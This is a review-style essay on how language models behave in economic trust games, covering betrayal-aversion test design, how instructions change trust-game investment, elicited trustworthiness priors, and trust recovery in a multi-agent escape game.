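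In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. Scores on an index of trust ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, while 20 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. The models therefore seem to differ much more in how they treat partners than in how they treat risk. But the two indices come from different games with different payoffs, so subtracting one from the other would not measure betrayal aversion.

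*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares agents that take risks alone with agents that take them in pairs, but in both cases the danger comes from a simulated predator. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports that 15 models turned against their own group after some of its members had targeted them, which is a reaction to betrayal rather than a reluctance to risk it.

There is much better evidence for the half of the comparison that involves chance. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. It varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens and asked each question 50 times. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 chose whichever option gave more tokens on average, almost regardless of the wording. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and less consistent.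 The sure amount at which it stopped choosing the gamble shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the choices were presented together or one at a time.

A model that only compares average payoffs should treat a partner and a pack of cards alike if the odds are the same. Many of the newest models might therefore show no betrayal aversion in a game described only by numbers, but nobody seems to have checked.

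### Setting up the comparison

A sound test can use Bohnet and Zeckhauser's payoffs, where the model chooses between a safe option that pays each side $10 and a risky option that pays either $15 each or $8 to the model's side and $22 to the other. The options should have neutral labels, without words like "trust" or "betray". The prompt should specify whose money is at stake, since a model may take different risks with its own tokens than with a user's savings.

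Only the source of the outcome should differ between the two versions. In the chance version, the experimenter draws one of 100 cards, 40 of which lead to the even split. In the partner version, the experimenter draws one of 100 people who have already made their decisions, 40 of whom chose the even split. The chance version also pays a second person, as the risky dictator game does. The experimenter can make the stated odds true by collecting and sorting real decisions beforehand, as Fetchenhauer and Dunning did.

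The prompt has to state the partner's odds as exactly as those of the cards. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between a bet with known even odds and a bet on an urn with unknown odds. Most preferred the known odds almost every time, far more often than people do. If a prompt gave a percentage for the cards but just called the partner "fairly reliable", a gap might reflect only this dislike of unknown odds.

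A model might not believe the odds it is given, even when they are exact. The experimenter can check by asking the model, in a separate conversation, how likely it thinks the good outcome is. A model that answers 40 percent for the cards and 30 percent for the people is more pessimistic about people, which is different from demanding better odds from people than from cards.

#### Describing the partner

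The partner should be a human in one version, a different model in another, and a copy of the model under test in a third. Each needs its own chance version, in which the same kind of partner receives the money but does not decide. Otherwise, a model that is more generous to humans than to other models would seem less betrayal-averse towards humans.

The beneficiary is likely to matter. In Mikaelson and colleagues' experiments, Kimi K3 switched to the sure amount 1.82 tokens earlier when choosing for a person than when choosing for itself. Claude Opus 5 switched 1.10 tokens earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction.

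The effect of naming the partner can also depend on the rest of the prompt. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models contribute up to 10 points a round to a shared pool. They told some models that they were playing another AI agent and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both players were instructed to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less when told it was playing itself. After the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and stopped asking for reasons, the difference fell to about half a point. Bo, Mok and Anderson, in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, also give a reason not to rely on a single description.

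A model may expect a copy of itself to choose as it would, and so disbelieve a statement that only 40 percent of copies choose the even split. The separate question about odds is therefore particularly useful in tests that use copies.

#### Asking for the choices

Asking the model for a choice at each probability is better than asking it for a MAP, for the reason Xie and colleagues found. Each question should go in a new conversation so that the model cannot copy its earlier answers.

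However, steps of 10 percentage points are too coarse for the newest models. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most frontier models switch abruptly from always taking the gamble to never taking it. If a model starts taking the risk at 31 percent when chance decides and at 39 percent when a partner does, a test at 30 and 40 percent would show no difference. The experimenter can use 10-point steps to find roughly where the model switches, then 1-point steps around there.

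A test should reverse the order of the options half the time and use several wordings and answer formats, because a model's answers can depend on these irrelevant details. Repeating the same question shows only how much the answers vary at random. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), reversing the order in which a prompt listed two actions reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in one model, Qwen3-14B. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing open answers with multiple choice significantly changed results in about half of the behavioural games tested.

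The main test should not include a persona. If a model answers as a teacher from Sydney, its choices show what it expects such a teacher to do. Wang and colleagues found that assigning models a persona, such as an occupation, changed their preferences but did not make their choices less consistent. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) also separates a model's default behaviour from its behaviour as a selfish or unselfish character. A company planning to deploy an agent should then repeat the test with the agent's actual instructions, which may change the result.

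Some models will refuse to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues report very high refusal rates for Claude Opus 5.5. The experimenter should report refusals separately, because counting them as safe choices could create a gap if the model refuses more often when a person is involved.

#### Changing the familiar numbers

The original payoffs appear in published papers, so a model may have learned how people answered from its training data. Bin Tareaf shows how to detect this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally, both get nothing after a rejection. Bin Tareaf instead gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so the responder would get more by rejecting any offer below 40.

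Only one of the twelve models adjusted its threshold correctly, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. Qwen3-32B started rejecting offers up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting them would have earned it more points. Its new threshold was close to the share that people typically reject in the ordinary game, which suggests that the model was recalling a human result.

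The same check works for betrayal aversion. Suppose the safe option pays each side $40, and the risky one pays either $50 each or $20 to the model's side and $80 to the other. A player who cares only about average earnings should take the risk when the chance of the $50 outcome is at least 67 percent, compared with 29 percent under the original payoffs. A model that still takes it at around 30 percent when chance decides is not responding to the new payoffs. A new cover story, such as one about suppliers or deliveries, would make the experiment harder to recognise.

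### From choices to a betrayal premium

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model answers each question 50 times with the original payoffs. The other side is a human who receives money in both versions but makes the decision in only one.

| Chance of the even split | Took the risk, chance decides | Took the risk, human decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 4% | 0% |
| 30% | 44% | 10% |
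| 40% | 92% | 38% |
| 50% | 100% | 78% |
| 60% | 100% | 98% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% |

The model's cutoff is the probability at which it would take the risk half the time. When chance decides, this lies between 30 and 40 percent. The share taking the risk rises by 48 points over that range and needs to rise by 6 to reach half, so the cutoff is:

30 + 10 × 6/48 = 31.25 percent

When a human decides, the cutoff lies between 40 and 50 percent:

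40 + 10 × 12/40 = 43 percent

The betrayal premium is the difference, 11.75 points. A negative premium would mean the model accepts worse odds from a partner than from chance, as GPT-4's characters seemed to do in the 72 and 21 percent result.

At a 40 percent chance of the even split, the risky option is worth $10.80 on average, 80 cents more than the safe one. The model takes it 92 percent of the time when a random draw determines the outcome but only 38 percent when a human does. The difference costs its side about 43 cents per decision.

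The premium in points depends on the payoffs, so it is not a good way to compare different games. Bohnet and colleagues' formula gives a better measure, b, which is the extra cost of betrayal as a fraction of the difference between the good and bad outcomes. If s is the cutoff when chance decides and m is the cutoff when a partner does:

b = (m − s) / (1 − m)

Here b is 0.1175/0.57, or about 0.21. The good and bad outcomes differ by $7, so the model behaves as if betrayal cost it an extra $1.44.

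Suppose the experimenter then switches to the larger payoffs, and the cutoffs rise to 69 percent for chance and 74 percent for a human. The premium has fallen from about 12 points to 5, but b is 0.19, almost the same as before, so the model's aversion to betrayal is fairly stable. If the cutoffs had stayed at 31 and 43 percent, the model would probably have been reproducing remembered numbers or ignoring the payoffs.

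The experimenter also needs to know how much the result depends on wording. Suppose that eight wordings of the original game, including the one in the table, give premiums of 15, 13, 12, 12, 11, 10, 9 and −2 points. The average is 10, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 14 based on the differences between wordings. Treating the 50 answers to a single wording as if they came from 50 people would make the result look more certain than it is. The wording that produced −2 is worth examining because it may contain a phrase that makes partners seem more attractive or the odds less clear.

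### Aversion or imitation

People who are averse to betrayal presumably expect it to feel bad, and some participants in Aimone and Houser's experiment chose not to find out what their partner had done. A betrayal premium in a model shows only how the model chooses, not whether it expects betrayal to feel bad. The model may have learned a general wariness of partners, or it may be copying what it has read about people.

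Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, show how readily models can copy human preferences. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value and said that people preferred one of them. The models then preferred it too, though less strongly when choosing it meant giving up half of their expected winnings.

In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion. According to one summary, people weigh losses almost twice as heavily as gains; according to another, only 1.07 times as heavily. The models showed more loss aversion in their own choices when the summary reported more of it, even though the research described loss aversion as a bias.

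This evidence has limits as an explanation of betrayal aversion. The researchers gave the models the research in the prompt and instructed them to answer using only the information provided, so copying it was close to following instructions. A paper read during training, among billions of other documents, may influence a model much less. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 are also old models, and newer ones that calculate average payoffs may copy less.

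*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) provides some evidence of more stable attitudes to risk, from tasks as different as flying a drone and deciding which patients to treat first. It also suggests that models acquire these attitudes from human accounts of decisions and from human feedback. If so, aversion and imitation don't fully exclude each other, because a tendency that begins as imitation can become a consistent part of how a model behaves. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) suggests checking whether a model still evaluates risks coherently when the structure of a decision changes, as well as whether its answers look human.

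A premium could also come from reasoning about what the user would want. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to invest a teachers' pension fund. Claude Opus 5 noticed that the riskier fund had the higher average return but chose the safer one because retired teachers would struggle to recover from a shortfall. It might refuse a risky partner on similar grounds, for example because users would probably be angrier about fraud than about bad luck. A test with realistic stories might therefore reveal a premium that the bare game does not. The model's explanation would not be enough to establish the cause of that premium, because Mikaelson and colleagues caution, as do Long and Teplica, that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually decides.

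One further experiment would describe in the prompt an invented study in which people demanded better odds when relying on a partner than on chance, or the reverse. If the model's premium changed direction to match the study's result, imitation would be the most likely explanation. A second experiment would use Aimone and Houser's method to prevent the model from ever learning what its own partner decided. If the premium then disappeared, it would look more like the human aversion to being betrayed. If it remained, that would suggest a general wariness of outcomes that depend on other agents' choices.

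A premium costs the agent the same amount whatever its source. If the purchasing agent cares only about average earnings and cannot check the work first, it should pay $200 in advance for a translation worth $600 when the chance of good work is above one third. With b at 0.21, as in the invented example, it would demand a chance of about 45 percent. It would therefore turn down a translator with a 40 percent chance of delivering good work, and give up an average gain of $40 each time.

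The source of an agent's caution affects what its owner can do about it. If the caution comes from the agent's estimate of what the user wants, telling the agent that the user cares only about average earnings might be enough. If it comes from imitating human behaviour described in the agent's recent input, it could change with the contents of the prompt, including messages from the partner the agent is deciding whether to trust.

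## How much language models invest in a partner

In published trust game studies, language models have sent anything from nothing to the whole stake, and they don't consistently send more or less than people. Changing a phrase in the prompt can move the same model from one extreme to the other.

### One model under three instructions

Li and colleagues ran models from 2024 and early 2025 against their three scripted partners for ten rounds. A model's score with each partner was the money it finished with, as a share of the most it could have earned from that partner ($100, $150 or $300).

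A trustor who never sends anything finishes with $100 whoever the partner is. When told to maximise profit, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini both scored 0.67 against the partner that returned half. That score means they earned $100 of a possible $150, so they sent nothing for ten rounds. Against the partner that returned everything, o1-mini scored 0.33, which is again $100, this time of a possible $300.

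The other scores convert in the same way. For each dollar sent, the sender loses $1 with the first partner, gains 50 cents with the second and gains $2 with the third. The table gives the average amount sent per round, out of $10. These averages are accurate only to about 15 cents because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | Instruction | Partner returns 0% | Partner returns 50% | Partner returns 100% |
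|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | maximise profit | $0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| o3-mini | be helpful | $0.80 | $9.40 | $9.40 |
| o3-mini | seek risk | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | maximise profit | $0.70 | $7.00 | $6.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | be helpful | $0.80 | $9.10 | $8.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | seek risk | $4.30 | $9.70 | $9.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | maximise profit | $0.60 | $4.90 | $5.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | be helpful | $1.00 | $5.50 | $6.10 |
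| GPT-4o-mini | seek risk | $4.00 | $8.50 | $8.50 |

When told to seek risk, o3-mini sent $10 in every round to a partner that never returned any money, and it finished with nothing. Under the same instruction, o1-mini finished with $13. Both models had the information to choose better, because the prompt included the average amount the partner had returned so far.

Li and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek's models can weigh a short-term objective against future returns, and that OpenAI's showed no sign of doing so. The "be helpful" results suggest a narrower conclusion. When told to be helpful, o3-mini almost stopped sending money to the partner that returned nothing and sent nearly everything to the other two. It could learn from a partner's record, but the instructions to maximise profit or seek risk seem to have stopped it from doing so. o3-mini also made more money when told to be helpful.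 It earned $147 and $288 from the two generous partners, compared with $100 and $120 when told to maximise profit, and the instruction cost it only $8 with the other partner.

### Why the profit-maximisers sent nothing

In the explanations that Li and colleagues published, the two OpenAI models reasoned that a partner who also wanted profit would keep everything. This is the textbook argument for a single-round game. One explanation called the game "one-shot", although it had ten rounds with the same partner.

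The prompt's confusing wording may be part of the reason the model didn't show more trust. The prompt copied the instructions for Berg's human subjects, who played once, so it said the model was "randomly matched" with someone it would not knowingly meet. A later line said the partner would stay the same. This also confused DeepSeek-R1, which decided in one transcript that each round probably brought a new partner.

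Sending nothing also kept the models from learning whether a partner would return money. In a later round, o3-mini justified keeping its money by pointing out that nothing had been sent or returned, but a partner who has received nothing has had no chance to return anything. DeepSeek-R1 considered sending a small amount first and raising it if some came back. Testing a partner with $1 in the first round risks only that $1, and finding one that returns half is worth $45 over the other nine rounds. DeepSeek-R1 was still too cautious when told to maximise profit, since it sent generous partners only $6 or $7 a round on average.

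In another transcript, DeepSeek-R1 recalled that people in trust experiments tend to return more than a third of the money, and decided to send all $10. Its partner was a short program, so this finding about people did not apply. A model that meets an unfamiliar translation agent may have no such research to recall, so it may behave quite differently.

Other changes to the prompt mattered less than the objective. Asking GPT-4o-mini to think step by step had no detectable effect. In earlier experiments with GPT models, neither hiding the number of rounds left nor adding a chance that the game would end early made a significant difference, although an uncertain ending can in theory support trust.

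### Opening moves and later rounds

Models have behaved most like people in single-round games without special instructions. The study *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* tested the website versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. In a single round, all three sent about half of their 12 points, which did not differ significantly from the human average.

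The resemblance weakened when the game lasted six rounds. People and Claude opened by sending more than 60 percent, while ChatGPT-4 and Bard stayed near half. When a trustee returned 10 percentage points more than before, human trustors sent about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely reacted, and Claude sent about 2 points less. Claude's higher opening disappeared in a version where a die roll could end the game early.

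The method may have caused some of this. The researchers asked each model to play both sides of 30 single-round games, or of five repeated games, in one reply. A model that writes both players' moves has no real partner to react to. In Li and colleagues' study, the models responded to a separate partner, and several adjusted strongly. The human data also came from only 82 people, all women, in an experiment designed to study testosterone.

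In an August 2026 study, Bin Tareaf found a similar pattern when models played a public goods game, in which players pay into a shared pool that benefits everyone. In the first round, eight of the eleven models with complete data contributed close to human levels, but by the last round none did. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but seven of the models contributed more at the end than at the start.

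Even in a single round, people and models that send similar amounts on average can differ in how much those amounts vary. In the 2023–24 study, the amounts people sent varied about twice as much as those sent by any one model. When people send half on average, some send everything and some send nothing, whereas a model may send close to half almost every time.

Across the whole study, the persona had 2 to 2.5 times as large an effect on the amounts sent and returned as the choice of model did. ChatGPT-4 sent 23 percent when told to play a selfish person and 73 percent when told to play an unselfish one. The $6.9 that Xie and colleagues' GPT-4 characters sent is close to the unselfish figure, so it may be a poor estimate of what GPT-4 sends by default.

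Background details in a persona also affect how much a model sends. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) gave models profiles based on real survey respondents. In both models compared, characters with more education or a higher social class sent more, though the two models sent different amounts overall. An owner who gives an agent a background to make it sound natural could therefore unintentionally change how much it trusts.

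### What models expect to get back

The amount a model sends depends on its expectations, its generosity and its attitude to risk. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tried to measure only the expectations, in the form of each model's prior, which is the share of the money it expects back from a trustee it has no evidence about.

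They did not simply ask for a number. They ran a loop with four steps:

1. Choose a starting return rate, such as 90 percent.
2. Simulate five trustees who have received $3, $9, $15, $21 and $27, and who return each dollar with a 90 percent chance.
3. Show the model the five results and ask what share of 100 tokens the next trustee will return.
4. Use the model's answer as the new return rate, simulate five new trustees and ask again.

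The model sees only the latest five results and combines them with its prior for each answer, so the influence of the starting rate fades while that of the prior remains.

Suppose, for example, that a model's prior is worth as much to it as $25 of evidence in which 37 percent of the money came back. The five trustees provide $75 of new evidence in each round. If r is the return rate used to simulate them, the model's next answer will on average be:

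(25 × 0.37 + 75 × r) / 100

Each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 37 percent. Starting from 90 percent, the answers fall to about 77, 67 and 59 percent in the first three rounds. After 30 rounds, the starting rate has almost no effect.

The loop recovers the full spread of a model's expectations about the rate only if each answer is a random draw from those expectations. If the model gives its best guess every time, the average is still right but the spread is too narrow. The prompt was for a single prediction, so the averages are probably more reliable than the spreads.

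Yan and colleagues ran the loop on 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026, with 30 runs from each of nine starting rates. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human pattern, in which trustees return 37 percent on average. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted that trustees would return less than that. The answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks, as if there were two kinds of trustee.

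Small differences in these expectations can matter a great deal if they straddle one-third, the share at which a trustor breaks even. A model that cares only about average earnings should send everything if it expects 37 percent back and nothing if it expects 30 percent.

It is less clear that the priors affect what models do. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4.1's prior to predict how much it would return when it played the trustee. The predictions correlated with its decisions at 0.82, but predictions based on human data did almost as well. They did not test whether a model's prior predicts how much it sends. They also prompted the model to imagine being a behavioural economist and described the game in its usual form, so GPT-4.1 may have recalled the published average.

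Expected returns changed considerably with the description of the players. GPT-4.1 predicted that a trustor described as neither kind nor competent would get back 18 percent. Describing the trustor as kind raised this to about 35 percent, while competent but not kind raised it to only about 20 percent.

### Friendly conversation and larger stakes

If descriptions can change what a model expects, a partner might attract more money just by being friendly. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, tested this in July 2025 with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one version, two copies of the same model made small talk, three messages each, before one decided how much to invest in the other. In others, the investing model read a prewritten friendly conversation, or its standing instructions described the partner as a trusted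 collaborator.

Without any of this, the three models invested an average of 71 percent of a $10 budget, 62 percent of $1,000 and 60 percent of $100,000. One model cut the share it invested from 58 to 33 percent as the budget grew, while the other two changed much less.

Small talk raised the average investment at $10 by 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on its style. At $100,000, the effect ranged from a drop of 10 points to a rise of 6. Gemini accounted for most of the increases. DeepSeek invested less after friendly conversations when the stakes were high, and Buyl and colleagues suggest that the friendliness made it suspicious.

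People also send a smaller share when more money is at stake, but they play for real money. The $100,000, like the money in the other experiments in this section, existed only in the prompt. The models may have learned to write cautiously about large sums without being any more careful when they control a real bank account. An experimenter could test this by giving an agent a real budget and comparing its payments with its answers in the game.

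Friendliness had a much clearer effect on opinions. Buyl and colleagues also had the partner argue against the model's answers to contentious yes-or-no questions. The model changed its answer 17 to 25 percentage points more often after small talk combined with instructions to trust the partner, although the arguments were identical. A seller's agent might therefore gain little by chatting before it asks for money, but more by chatting before it makes claims about its product.

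### Stated trust and money sent

How much a model says it trusts a partner is a poor guide to how much it will invest. Buyl and colleagues gave their models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure trust between close partners, with scores for dependability, faith and predictability. In the 2026 conference version of their study, they compared these scores with investment across 24 ways of building trust. All nine correlations were negative, from −0.04 to −0.54, so if anything, the methods that raised stated trust more tended to raise investment less.

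Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, compared models' predictions with the models' own behaviour. They asked Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024, how traits such as age or openness affect the amount people send in the trust game. The same models then played the game as 50 characters with those traits.

The models often predicted correctly which groups would send more, but when asked for dollar amounts, they greatly overestimated how much the traits would matter. In their predictions, openness accounted for a large part of the variation between characters, but it explained far less in the game.

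Models also had trouble predicting their own decisions as a particular character. Mannekote and colleagues told them how the trustee would behave (it returned $1, $3 or $5 each round) and asked them to forecast how much they would send in each of up to six rounds. Their errors generally grew the further ahead they forecast.

The researchers then put beliefs about the traits into the prompt. Including a model's own predictions made the Llama models' behaviour more consistent with them, but made Gemma's less consistent. None of the models reliably followed beliefs that differed from its own. An owner who writes "older firms are more reliable" in an agent's instructions therefore cannot assume that the agent's payments will reflect that belief. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models, which they did not test, may be more consistent.

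Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, found an even sharper split between forecasts and decisions. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, on about 12,000 invented documents each. In one copy's documents, people mostly use AI chatbots to help others, and in another's, they mostly use them to exploit others.

Both copies then played the trust game with a chatbot user who had been generous in ten earlier exchanges. Both expected about $15 back if they sent $10. The first copy sent about $8.60, but the second sent only $3.70. The researchers repeated the experiment with an unfamiliar person and a model called OLMo. The copy that had read about exploitation expected $13.20 back if it sent $10, but it sent only $1.10. The other copy sent $3.40, although it expected slightly less back, $12.60.

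Dislike of risk might explain some of this caution. The forecast may also have played no part in the decision, since the model made them in separate conversations. In either case, correcting a model's expectations may not be enough to change how much it invests.

Kumar and colleagues also replaced the person's decision with a random device that had the same record. The money the device did not return still went to another participant. After ten exchanges with very low returns, the Qwen copy that had read about exploitation sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to the device. The other copy sent $4.30 to a person and $5.40 to the device.

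This comes close to testing betrayal aversion, but the record did not establish the odds of future returns. A model might reasonably expect a dishonest person to stay dishonest but blame the device's record on bad luck. Even so, $7.19 is a lot to send to a device that has returned so little. The copy's distrust of people led it to refuse a bad partner but did not help it recognize that the device was also a poor bet.

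### Whether models lean in one direction

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) reviews 15 studies from 2022 to 2026 and argues that models differ from people in a consistent direction, towards being fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game's theoretical solution. In the trust game, however, any difference in the amount sent would fit this pattern, because a more cooperative player sends more than people do and a player closer to the theoretical solution sends less.

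The review contains little about trust. Its table lists the trust game for only one study, a 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 88,595 people, which found the models hard to tell apart from people on average. Teo relied largely on abstracts and could rarely extract the size of a difference. The clearest figure is from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or gain at the other's expense. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time in a single round, compared with 37 percent for people.

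Newer models fall both above and below that human figure. In experiments published in April 2026, Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.4 48.4 percent and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent. Trust index scores also fell above and below the human level. The company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did.

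Teo also suggests that the differences arise because models retrieve the textbook solutions of famous games, whereas people have to use limited mental effort to work out what to do. This explanation fits o1-mini and o3-mini when their goal was profit, but not o3-mini when its goal was to be helpful. It fits only some of the models in Affonso's repeated games. In the tenth and last round, where the textbook answer is not to cooperate, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57 percent of the time.

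Differences between companies' models may persist for a while. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports higher average trust scores for Claude Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5.2 in five of six repeated games. But a company's models can change quickly. Affonso found that cooperation by OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent in Gemini 3.

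The newest models with published trust-game results appear to be those in Affonso's study, which include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leading models of late 2026 seem to have no published results, and the amounts sent have changed so much between generations that it is risky to guess how much those models would send.

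## How a model's trust changes after a partner fails

A generous agent may send money to a partner it doesn't trust, so the amount sent is an imperfect measure of trust. Measuring whether an agent pays to check its partner's work avoids this problem, because the partner gains nothing from the check. Suppose the purchasing agent can pay a reviewer $10 to read a sample of the translation. If it declines, it saves $10 but risks accepting a bad translation.

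Some agents check a lot because they are cautious. A researcher can account for this by measuring how often the same agent checks a partner it knows nothing about. If an agent checks strangers' work half the time and a reliable partner's work a tenth of the time, the difference measures the trust the partner has earned. If the partner then makes a mistake, later checks show how much of that trust the agent withdraws and how soon it comes back.

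### The escape game

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, applied this method to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In Chen's game, agents A, B, C and D need a four-part password to escape. Each starts with four coins and an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. Agents can see a public list of who has endorsed an answer to each puzzle, but not one another's puzzles or answers.

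In every round, each agent chooses one of three actions:

- pass
- pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently
- volunteer a complete password, using endorsed answers it may not have checked

A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and the others score nothing.

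A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D is a script, and Chen decides in advance when it will be wrong. Nobody tells the other agents when D makes a mistake, but they can infer it if they solve D's puzzle and get a different answer, or if a volunteer dies.

The agents played a series of games together and carried a written summary from one game to the next. In one condition, D was always right. In the others, which each lasted 11 games, D was wrong in game 1 only, games 1 and 2, games 1 to 3, games 4 and 5, or games 1 and 5. Chen compared all of these with a memoryless version of the same model, which reasoned normally within a game but had no record of earlier ones.

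### How trust forms

The table shows the average combined number of checks A, B and C made per game, and the share of those checks aimed at D.

| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong in game 1 | Share aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D, D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
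| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

When D was reliable, the first four models made 58 to 85 percent fewer checks than their memoryless versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4 mini made somewhat fewer checks, but Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether the drop was statistically significant.

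Trust in D doesn't explain all of the drop in checks, since the agents also stopped checking one another. They may have learned that the team could escape without so many checks. Chen answers that checking depended on D's record. That is true of Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro, which checked more if D had been wrong in the first game. But Sonnet made 2.2 checks per game either way, and stayed close to that figure in every condition except the one in which D failed in games 4 and 5. Most of Sonnet's drop therefore seems to come from experience of the game, not from D's reliability.

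### Who gets checked after a failure

Failures in games 4 and 5 are the best test of how a model withdraws trust, because D has already been right three times. A failure in game 1 comes before the agents have any reason to trust D, so it can only slow the growth of trust. When D failed in games 4 and 5, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game, compared with 1.3 when D was always right, and Sonnet averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2.

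Models also differed in which teammates they checked. After a failure in game 1, GPT-5.1 used nearly half of its checks on D, up from 7 percent without memory, and the share Gemini Pro used on D also rose sharply. The Claude models divided their checks among their teammates much as they had without memory. Chen describes this as rechecking the whole team, which would mean that one unreliable agent makes working with every other agent take more checking. That description fits Opus better than Sonnet, whose total number of checks did not rise.

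When D failed in both games 1 and 2, the Claude models also concentrated on D, giving it more than half of their checks. Multiplying the number of checks by that share gives about 1.2 checks of D per game for each model, almost exactly the figure for their memoryless versions. D had lost the trust it had earned, and the models again treated it like a stranger, while the other teammates kept most of their earned trust.

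### Two failures together or apart

As D kept giving correct answers in later games, the models again checked it less. Within 11 games, most did not return to checking as little as they did with a D that had never failed. Chen found that this recovery depended more on when D failed than on how many times.

An agent that simply counted evidence would ignore timing. It could estimate the chance of another failure with this rule:

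(failures so far + 1) / (games so far + 2)

The estimate starts at 50 percent, falls after each correct answer and rises after each failure. Before game 11, it is 25 percent for any D that has failed twice. The last column of the table below averages the estimate over the games in which D was right, the same games used for the Claude figures.

| D wrong in games | Share aimed at D, Opus | Share aimed at D, Sonnet | Evidence counter's average estimate |
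|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% | 42% |
| 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% | 34% |

The counter's averages differ slightly because it counts the failures at different times, but the difference is far too small to explain Sonnet's behaviour. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at D after two early failures in a row and 24 percent after two separate ones, the same share as when D was never wrong. Giving recent games more weight would not explain the gap either, because the later of the two separate failures is more recent than either of the consecutive ones.

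Chen suggests that the models remember a partner's record as a short story. Two failures in a row make a simple story in which D is unreliable, while two separate failures do not. This is plausible because the models relied on a written summary. A researcher could test it by giving them a complete list of D's results instead. A more sophisticated reasoner might also care about timing, since consecutive failures could mean something is broken, but nine correct answers in a row should then suggest that somebody has fixed it.

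The finding is narrower than Chen's summary of it. The total number of checks was almost the same after the early pair of failures as after separate failures, and only the share aimed at D changed. Opus also aimed a smaller share at D after failures in games 4 and 5 than after separate failures, the opposite of what Chen's general claim predicts. Opus's three figures are in the same order as the counter's but much further apart.

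In the last three games, Opus still aimed 55 percent of its checks at D when D had failed in games 1 and 2, compared with 39 percent when D had failed in games 4 and 5. GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro checked D more after the later failures, as would be expected if they gave recent evidence more weight. GPT-5.1's share rose from 82 percent after the early failures to 92 percent after the later ones, and Gemini Pro's rose from 21 to 43 percent. These models may therefore use a partner's record in different ways.

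### The cost of never trusting

In every condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest, with between 0.7 and 1.2 coins per agent per game, and GPT-5.1 scored highest. GPT-5.1's score fell from 3.8 coins when D was always right to 2.6 when D failed three times.

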